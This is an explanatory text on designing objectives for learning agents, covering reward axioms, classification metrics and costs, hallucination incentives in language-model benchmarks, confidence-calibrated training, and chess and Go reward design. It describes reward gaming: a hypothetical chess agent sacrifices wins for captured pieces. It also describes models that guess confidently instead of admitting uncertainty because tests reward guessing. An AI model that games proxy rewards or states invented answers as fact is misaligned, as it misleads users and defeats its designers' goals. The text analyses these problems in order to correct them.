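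*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that dislike of risk can also conflict with independence. Suppose an investor scores a strategy by its average profit minus four times the variance, a measure of how much the profit varies. Sure profits of 1 and 2 score 1 and 2. A fair coin toss between them has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5, less than either sure profit. If the investor instead gave each run any score of its own and averaged those scores, the coin toss would score halfway between the two sure profits.

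### Outcomes that are infinitely bad

Designers sometimes say that an agent must avoid accidents no matter what else it gives up. Taken literally, this requirement violates the continuity axiom. If the reward is 1 for a delivery and −1,000,000 for an accident, the agent will accept an extra accident risk of just under one in a million for each additional parcel. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero.

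Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, studied goals with one outcome so bad that no gain among safe outcomes justifies any chance of it. They showed that such a goal needs two numbers, compared in order of priority. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and considers the rest of its reward only to choose between equally safe policies. In their four-step example, the agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is more dangerous than the other route, but takes it when both are equally dangerous. The mathematician Melvin Hausner had proved in 1954 that preferences which meet the other three axioms but not continuity can always be represented by a list of utilities compared in order of priority.

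Few designers would want an agent with these priorities, though, because it would give up every delivery it could make to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a billion. Most people who say "at all costs" probably mean that an accident should carry a very large penalty, which a single reward can include.

### What remains of the dispute

The two sides disagree less about intelligence itself than their papers' titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can produce some abilities, including learning and imitation. They also accept that evolution, which they describe as optimising only for reproductive fitness, produced animals with many separate drives. An artificial agent might in principle develop its own objectives from a single reward in the same way, but they think building them in is more practical.

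Their practical arguments hold even when a suitable single reward exists. An agent that has learned about speed and care separately can adapt almost immediately when its owner decides that care matters more, whereas an agent trained only on the combined score has to learn again. Separate scores also let people explain a bad decision by showing which objective the agent sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced. And the engineers who train a system are often not the people who should decide how much safety to give up for a shorter journey.

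### Values that nobody can rank

Completeness, the first axiom, raises a different problem. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Similarly, a person may have no common unit for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

Having no ranking of two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose somebody cannot choose between a career in music and one in law. If they were truly indifferent, an extra £100 a year in the law job would make them choose law. If it doesn't, no pair of numbers describes their view, because equal numbers would mean that the £100 was enough to make them choose law, and unequal numbers would mean that they already preferred one career.

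A designer in this position can still write a reward and train an agent on it, but the reward will contain a ranking that nobody holds. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to know what the five conditions exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose giving up rewards.

### Other languages for objectives

Several alternatives already exist. In *linear temporal logic*, a designer writes a formula with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula is either true or false for each run, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. A *limit average* is the average reward per step over an endless run. Both can express the goal of keeping a robot out of a certain room, and so can an ordinary discounted reward. The table compares three robots, with a reward of −1 for each step in the room and γ = 0.99 for the discounted return.

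| Robot | Probability of never entering | Limit average | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is in the room on its first step only | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Has a 0.1% chance of being in the room on every step | 0 | −0.001 | −0.1 |

All three languages rank the well-behaved robot first or joint first, but they rank the others differently. The formula treats both intruders as equally bad. The limit average ignores a single early visit, while the discounted return ranks the robot with that visit last.

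A designer can sometimes remove a disagreement by choosing a different formula or reward, but not always. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, they proved whether one could produce all the rankings of policies that the other could, in every environment. The main alternatives each have a blind spot:

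- Temporal logic gives each run only a pass or a fail. When nothing is left to chance, it therefore cannot put three policies in strict order.
- A limit average cannot distinguish policies that differ only during an initial period, however long that period is.
- Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, change only slightly when the policy changes slightly. The probability of never entering the room drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the robot has any fixed chance of entering on each step.

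A designer can also apply a nonlinear function to the expected return. For example, a policy might score 1 if it succeeds at least half the time and 0 otherwise. A policy that succeeds on 50% of its runs then scores the same as one that succeeds on 90%. No score for individual runs can reproduce this rule, because if a successful run scores higher than a failed one, more successes always raise the average.

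Subramani and colleagues compared 17 methods of specifying an objective. They found that temporal logic, reward machines, limit averages and nonlinear functions of the expected return can each express an objective that the other three cannot. Some methods, such as ranking every policy by preference, are more expressive than any of these four, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. The comparison assumes a constant discount factor and agents whose choices depend only on the current state, so the results could differ for agents with memory.

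Other researchers have since questioned whether reward is the right starting point. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long problems such as the video game *Zelda*, and proposes planning with goals and constraints instead. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) also objects to turning every goal directly into a reward function, partly because people have to specify goals to machines.

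Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to keep rewards without treating them as the goal itself. They compare a reward to a sentence and the ranking of policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Two descriptions of a goal can mean much the same but differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" lead to similar behaviour, but cooking is easier to plan because one can start by thinking of a dish. Similarly, Markov rewards have survived partly because they suit dynamic programming, an efficient method of calculating long-term values one step at a time, even though many of the other goal languages that Abel and Ho list can express more.

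### Finding a reward that exists

Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward from any preferences meeting their five conditions. But the designer must supply those preferences by saying which of two gambles over whole histories is better, including histories that nobody has imagined yet. A designer who could do this for every pair of gambles would already have a complete account of the true objective, and the algorithm would only translate it into a reward.

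The algorithms of Abel and colleagues need similar help. Given a full model of a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, their method works as follows:

1. It lists the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single choice.
2. It calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less.
3. It writes down inequalities under which every acceptable policy earns more than its unacceptable neighbours, and equations that give all the acceptable policies the same return.
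4. It solves for the rewards, or reports that no Markov reward exists, as it would for the warehouse robot.

The researchers tried this on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance that the agent slips sideways. They specified two very cautious policies as acceptable. Agents trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them, while agents trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire behaved slightly differently. But the designers had to know the right behaviour before they could compute the reward. Even this grid has 4⁹ = 262,144 policies, because the agent chooses between four moves on each of nine squares.

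A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who isn't sure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a correct reward, even though each possible environment has one.

Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel. One can describe everything a squirrel does as maximising a single reward called survival, but an engineer who wanted to build an artificial squirrel would still not know what to reward.

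## When does classification accuracy reward bad decisions?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients into ill and healthy. It is one of the simplest agents, because each run lasts a single step. The state is a patient's record, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. There are no later rewards to discount, so the expected return is the share of cases labeled correctly, called *accuracy*. The designer doesn't have to deal with memory or long runs, but still has to decide what each outcome is worth.

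Suppose 10,000 people are screened for a serious illness and 100 of them have it. A program that calls everyone healthy is right about 9,900 people, so its accuracy is 99%. A blood test finds 90 of the 100 ill people but also flags 495 healthy ones. It is right about 9,495 people (90 ill and 9,405 healthy), so its accuracy is 94.95%. An agent rewarded for accuracy would learn to ignore the blood test.

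Suppose a missed illness does 100 units of harm and a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary examination, does 1. Calling everyone healthy misses all 100 ill people, so it does 100 × 100 = 10,000 units of harm. The blood test misses 10 people and raises 495 false alarms, so it does 10 × 100 + 495 = 1,495 units, about 15% as much, even though it is less accurate.

### A threshold from two costs

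The two costs also determine when to flag a person. Let p be the probability that the person is ill, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the person costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not flagging costs p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

With M = 100 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. Of the 585 people the blood test flags, 90 (15.4%) are ill. Of the other 9,415, only 10 (about 0.1%) are ill. The threshold lies between these two percentages, so the clinic should follow the test result.

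Accuracy penalizes both errors equally, so it favors calling someone ill only if their chance of illness is above one half. A flagged person's chance is 15.4%, so the most accurate policy is to call everyone healthy, even the flagged people. Accuracy and total penalty can diverge widely. Flagging all 10,000 people is only 1% accurate, but its penalty of 9,900 is slightly lower than the penalty for flagging nobody.

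Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, present the general result. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, and they call the average cost per case *regret*. If a program's probabilities are reliable, the best threshold is c itself. They also show that

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (regret at c = 1/2)

The formula holds because every error counts as one half when c = 1/2, so the error rate is twice the regret. A court that picked a program by its accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, everyone who is treated suffers the side effects, whether or not they have cancer. Under this model, judging the screening by accuracy treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

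Researchers still rely on accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on general machine learning, one on fairness and one on health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classification reported accuracy. Papers at the health conference more often reported the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a program ranks people. Fewer than 15% of papers used the probability scores that Flores and colleagues recommend for most real decisions. The language model may have misread some papers, but probably not enough to account for such a large gap.

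### What the other measures assume

Researchers who distrust accuracy can use many other measures, each with its own assumption about how harmful each kind of error is. We can compare these measures by adding a second, more cautious test that flags only 40 people, 30 of whom are ill.

| | Call everyone healthy | Cautious test | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 10 | 495 |
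| Accuracy | 99% | 99.2% | 94.95% |
| Precision | undefined | 75% | 15.4% |
| Recall | 0% | 30% | 90% |
| F1 | 0% | 43% | 26% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 65% | 92.5% |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 7,010 | 1,495 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who are ill, and *recall* is the share of ill people who are flagged. Precision leaves out the people a test misses, so a test that flagged only one obviously ill person would score 100%. Flagging everyone gives 100% recall, because recall leaves out false alarms. Either measure works well when the number of flags is fixed, as in a hospital with 50 free beds. Each extra ill person flagged then means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so precision, recall and total cost all rank the tests in the same order.

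The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of common measures, describes it as especially useful when one category is rare. But its formula counts misses and false alarms equally, so in the screening example the cautious test scores higher than the blood test, even though it does almost five times as much harm.

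*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of ill people flagged and the share of healthy people cleared. Each miss lowers it by 1/200 and each false alarm by 1/19,800, so a miss counts 99 times as much. This is close to the true ratio of 100 only by coincidence, because 99 is the ratio of healthy to ill people in the data. In a clinic where a fifth of the patients were ill, a miss would count only four times as much as a false alarm, although missing an illness would do no less harm there.

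In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) base the weights on the costs instead. Their *weighted accuracy* counts each ill person M times and each healthy person F times. The blood test then scores 92.5%, the cautious test 64.8% and calling everyone healthy 49.7%, which ranks them from lowest total cost to highest. A miss harms some patients more than others, so Lombardo and colleagues also simulated costs that varied from case to case. Weighted accuracy still followed the total cost closely in almost every scenario.

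The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is meant for programs that output a score rather than a label. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every predicted probability by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, even though it could push every patient below a 1% threshold. AUC therefore suits a hospital that will treat the highest-scoring patients but doesn't yet know how many places it will have. Flores and colleagues repeat an objection from the statistician David Hand to using AUC when doctors can treat each patient independently. AUC averages over many thresholds, and the program's own scores determine how much each threshold counts, so comparing two programs for the same clinic by AUC applies different assumptions to each about how harmful each kind of error is.

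Liu and colleagues add that AUC can look deceptively good when illness is rare. The blood test's 495 false alarms are only 5% of the healthy people, yet they outnumber the ill people it finds by more than five to one. Whether that is a fault depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. If it is 100 times worse, the clinic should accept the false alarms.

Medical statisticians often use *net benefit*, which starts from a single threshold t:

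net benefit = (ill people found − healthy people flagged × t/(1 − t)) / people tested

At a threshold of t = 1/101, each false alarm cancels a hundredth of a detection. The blood test's net benefit is therefore (90 − 4.95)/10,000, about the same as finding 85 ill people with no false alarms. Net benefit ranks tests in the same order as total cost, provided that the clinic knows its threshold.

When the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend *proper scoring rules*, which score a stated probability and give the best expected score to an honest one. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

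p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q = p. The Brier score is also twice the average regret when every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a result that dates from 1966. *Log loss*, another proper rule, gives more weight to values of c near 0 and 1, where one error is far worse than the other.

Critics of the Brier score reply that it averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues agree and average over a plausible range instead. Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines and researchers have suggested risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% for prescribing it. One model, which they had tuned to the 2% threshold, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three models. Averaged over only the range from 1.66% to 3%, its score was the best of the four, 0.000545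 against 0.000662. Somebody still has to choose the range, but doctors who disagree about the exact threshold may be able to agree on a range.

### Where accuracy is the right measure

Advice on when to use accuracy often focuses on how common each category is. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) recommends accuracy mainly when the categories are about equally common, and suggests measures such as balanced accuracy for other data. Lombardo and colleagues disagree, arguing that a rare category is no reason to abandon accuracy if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

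Accuracy ranks methods correctly when every error costs the same. Suppose a post office is sorting 10,000 letters, 100 for a village and the rest for a city, and each letter in the wrong bag costs £1 to redirect. Putting every letter in the city bag costs £100. A sorting machine that makes as many errors of each kind as the blood test, missorting 10 village letters and 495 city letters, costs £505. The cheaper method has the higher accuracy, 99% against 94.95%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, against 92.5% for the machine, because balanced accuracy weights an error on a village letter 99 times as heavily as one on a city letter.

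Balanced accuracy is still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a program can tell the two categories apart, though the post office doesn't need to know this. Putting everything in the city bag scores 50%, which shows that it takes no ability to distinguish them.

Even when both kinds of error are equally harmful, that isn't enough to justify using accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Calling everyone healthy is 99% accurate in the screening programme but only 80% accurate in a clinic where a fifth of the patients are ill. Flores and colleagues add that the people affected should agree on the trade-off. They think few real decisions meet all these conditions, but for those that do, accuracy has the advantage that everybody understands it.

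### When the label is a proxy

All of these measures compare a program's output with a label, so a perfect score means little if the label records the wrong thing. Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted the cost of each patient's care. The algorithm used cost as a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

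The proxy failed because the health system spends less on Black patients, who have unequal access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000 a year while the other costs $8,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the more expensive patient higher priority for help. A different threshold or scoring rule would not correct this, because the algorithm already predicts spending correctly.

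The researchers detected the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a different label, a combination of health and cost, and the bias fell by 84% when the algorithm predicted it.

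### Tests that pay for guesses

Unlike the screening program, a language model taking a test can say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage models from doing so. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Any guess that might be right, even a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday, has a higher average score than "I don't know".

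Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained made-up facts.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the effect. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score in the last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

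| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. OpenAI intended the test to measure more than accuracy. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly with few wrong answers, and it counts unanswered questions separately.

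The size of the penalty should depend on how sure a model ought to be before it answers. If wrong answers cost L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. To make the two equal at a chosen threshold t, set t − (1 − t)L = 0, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty L for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold t of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The calculation is the same as in screening, with L as the loss from a wrong answer and the missed point as the loss from not answering, so t = L/(L + 1). A test can create the same incentive by awarding t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

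Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, because how confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. For example, inventing the maximum load of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If the penalty is not stated, a model that rarely guesses does best on some tests and one that often guesses does best on others. Stating it lets the same model adjust how readily it guesses to suit each test.

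Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models of late 2025 and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy for invented answers, in which the model answers twice and says it doesn't know if the two answers disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four models' scores, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55.

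The models were told the penalty, and they declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But without the remedy, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows which methods each scoring rule favours. It is weaker evidence that accuracy scores caused the guessing, since nobody retrained a model. Kalai and colleagues describe another cause. A language model first learns to predict text, and it can't infer one-off facts, such as obscure birthdays, from patterns. They calculate that if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. They argue that later training should remove these false answers, and that accuracy scores are one reason it doesn't.

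*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two more explanations for hallucination, which it presents as complementary to that of Kalai and colleagues. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. The other is a 2024 mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would make some hallucination unavoidable. The proof doesn't conflict with the argument about scoring, because a model that can't always be right can still decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response.

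Kalai and colleagues concede that people using a chatbot seldom say how sure it should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated penalties may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Their three categories also don't include hedged replies, such as an answer that the model labels as a guess.

### Training a model to know when it may be wrong

If scoring rules encourage guessing, a different reward in training should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, with each answer. They then combined the usual reward for correctness with a Brier score:

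reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01.

This reward doesn't encourage a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence to get a perfect Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the most probable answer earns the most. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.25 on average.

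Replacing the Brier score with log loss would bring the problem back, because the coin toss would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer. Both scoring rules are proper, but log loss has no upper limit, so its penalties can exceed the single point for being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model to answer questions, sometimes after removing the paragraphs that contained the answer. Accuracy was 63.0% with the correctness reward alone and 62.1% with the combined reward. The average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate fell from 0.37 with the correctness reward alone to 0.03 with the combined reward. A model that always claimed to be certain and got 37% of questions wrong would have a gap of 0.37.

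The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) gives another reason to score confidence separately. It reports that small models can judge their own reliability about as well as leading models, and that among several leading models, the more accurate ones were not better at judging their own reliability.

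When a model states its confidence, the user must still decide when to trust the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make that decision itself, using a threshold t in the prompt and a penalty of t/(1 − t). An earlier team had tried the same reward, but their model behaved almost identically at every threshold.

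He and colleagues traced the failure to the learning algorithm. It has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At 90%, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. In both cases the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know", and such groups were rare.

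After the researchers removed the division, penalties at thresholds near 100% became large enough to destabilise training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. By the end, a threshold of 90% gave a reward of 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, which still average zero when 90% of answers are right.

As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the resulting model declined across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% requested in the prompt.

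## How should winning at chess or Go be scored?

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 for drawing the natural rewards, with 0 for every move before the end. The expected return is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Tournament scoring of 1, ½ and 0 ranks policies in the same order, because it halves each final reward and adds ½. Adding a constant caused problems in the corridor because longer runs collected it more often, but in chess the agent receives it only once, at the end of the game.

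Discounting, however, would change the task. Suppose a player can choose between an attack and a slow endgame. The attack wins 80% of the time and loses 20%, ending the game on the tenth move either way, while the endgame is certain to win on the seventieth. With γ = 0.99, the attack has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.99⁹, about 0.55, and the endgame returns 0.99⁶⁹, about 0.50, so the agent would give up a certain win for a faster but riskier one. Chess games always end, because a rule stops them after too many moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a designer can safely leave out the discount.

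### Shannon's evaluation function

A program rewarded only at the end of the game still needs a way to choose each move. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that with perfect play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. A function that returned +1, 0 or −1 accordingly would let a program play perfectly while looking only one move ahead.

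Such a function exists for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is losing when every column contains an even number of ones. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for chess. Working backwards from every possible ending would mean calculating about 10¹²⁰ variations, which Shannon estimated would take more than 10⁹⁰ years at a million a second.

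He therefore proposed an *evaluation function*, an estimate of how good a position is:

f = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the differences in kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the differences in doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is the difference in the number of legal moves. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop, and White has one doubled pawn and 30 legal moves to Black's 25, the position is worth 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 to White. Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else on the board combined.

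The program looks a few moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works back, assuming that White will choose the highest number available and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, which lead to values of +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. Shannon warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. If the program stops looking after White takes a queen but before Black takes one back, White appears to be nine points ahead.

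An evaluation function is a kind of value estimate. It is good if it leads to winning moves, and a high value is not a goal in itself. Shannon called his own coefficients rough and said that such chess principles probably all have counterexamples. Later programs learned their estimates from results instead. Tesauro (1995) described TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions from the outcomes of games against itself.

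### Why captures should earn nothing

In the chapter that gives the natural rewards, Sutton and Barto warn against using a table of piece values as a reward. Captures happen throughout the game, so such a reward would give an agent feedback long before the result, but the agent might find a way to take pieces even if doing so lost it the game.

Suppose the agent receives Shannon's values for the pieces it captures, plus 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It can either checkmate Black immediately or take Black's queen and then be checkmated. The checkmate earns 1, while taking the queen and losing earns 9 − 1 = 8, so losing brings the higher reward. Many video-game scores can lead to the same mistake because they reward players for things they pick up along the way.

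Raising the stakes to 200 for a win and −200 for a loss fixes this case, since captured pieces could never make up the difference. But the conflict remains. If we ignore draws, each percentage point of winning probability is worth 4 points, so the agent would give up one percentage point to capture a rook worth 5. It would also postpone a certain checkmate until it had captured all of its opponent's other pieces.

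The same piece values do much less harm inside an evaluation function. A reward for capturing a queen stays in the return whatever happens next, but an estimate can be revised. Once Shannon's program searches far enough ahead to find the checkmate, the −200 for the lost king outweighs the 9 for the queen, and the program looks for another move. A learning agent that keeps winning queens but losing games will likewise lower its estimates of the positions where this happens. Sutton and Barto therefore suggest putting knowledge of how to play into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, and keeping the reward for what the designer wants done.

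### What is a draw worth?

A designer who rewards only the result still has to decide where a draw falls between a win and a loss. For example, a player might have to choose between move C, which wins 30% of the time, draws 60% and loses 10%, and move D, which wins 45%, draws 10% and loses 45%. Under the usual reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, C is worth 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.2 and D is worth 0, so C is better.

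A player who must win the last round to take the tournament should choose D. For that player a draw is as bad as a loss, and D wins more often. If a draw is worth d, the two moves are worth

C = 0.2 + 0.6d

D = 0.1d

and C is better as long as d is above −0.4.

| What the player needs | Value of a draw | Move C | Move D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a draw | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The usual reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
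| Points under football scoring (3, 1, 0) | −1/3 | 0 | −0.03 |
| A win | −1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The third row rescales football's points so that a win is still worth 1 and a loss −1. Some chess tournaments have used football's system to discourage draws. With this scoring, C is still preferable to D, but only slightly.

Chess engines have long offered a setting for this, usually called *contempt*. An engine with positive contempt counts a draw as somewhat worse than an even position and keeps the game complicated, which makes sense against a weaker opponent. Negative contempt makes it head for a draw when it can. A small adjustment wouldn't change the choice between C and D, which changes only when the value of a draw falls below −0.4.

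Changing the value of a draw after training works properly only if the engine estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A single estimate of 0.2 could describe move C or a move that wins 60% of the time, loses 40% and never draws. For the player who must win, C is worth −0.4 and the other move 0.2, but no formula can recover that difference from the single number.

### Winning or winning by more

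Go has a score as well as a winner. Two players place stones on a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and each gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end. White moves second and usually receives 7.5 extra points, called *komi*, as compensation. The half point rules out draws. Because the score also gives a winning margin, a designer has to decide whether an agent should get more reward for winning by 30.5 points than for winning by half a point.

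Suppose White has a safe move that wins by 0.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5. An ambitious move wins by 20.5 points 70% of the time and otherwise loses by 9.5. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.8 for the safe move and 0.4 for the ambitious one. The expected margin is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 points for the safe move and 0.7 × 20.5 − 0.3 × 9.5 = 11.5 points for the ambitious one. An agent trained to maximise the margin would therefore choose the ambitious move, which raises its risk of losing from 10% to 30%.

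The conflict arises because players make mistakes. If both sides played perfectly, the move that guaranteed the largest margin from a winning position would also guarantee the win. Shannon noted that in chess, for players who never err, the smallest winning advantage is "as good as mate in one". For everyone else, a lead also leaves room for later errors. An agent trained on wins already accounts for this, to the extent that its estimates are accurate, because positions with more room for error win more often.

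Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board, received a reward only for winning. Spectators noticed that it gave up points near the end of games it was winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that all winning final positions were equivalent for it. If two moves are certain to win, one by 10 points and the other by 2, they earn the same reward. And if giving up 3 points raises the chance of winning from 98% to 98.5%, it also raises the expected reward.

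Scoring only wins and losses is right for a tournament. It is less helpful to a student who wants the best endgame move, because the program may recommend one that wastes points. It can also be a problem in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. The stronger side's estimated chance of winning may be close to zero after every move, so the estimates barely distinguish good moves from bad ones.

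### KataGo's combined reward

KataGo, an open-source Go program, keeps winning as the main aim and adds a smaller amount for the score. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced the addition to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. For a final margin of x points, the total is

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

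Sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The board's width, b, is 19 at full size. The centre, x₀, is the margin that KataGo predicts at the start of its search for a move. The weight of the score, c, was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

The arctangent levels off in both directions, so the score term stays between −c and c. With c = 0.4, any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6, so no margin can make a certain loss better than a certain win. Levelling off also keeps the program from pursuing huge, unlikely gains. If x₀ = 0, going from 0 to 20 points ahead adds about 0.21, while going from 100 to 120 adds less than 0.01.

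That would leave KataGo little reason to play well in an already lopsided game, so it moves the centre before each search. When it is 60 points ahead, five more points would add 0.066 with the centre at 60, but only 0.006 with the centre at 0.

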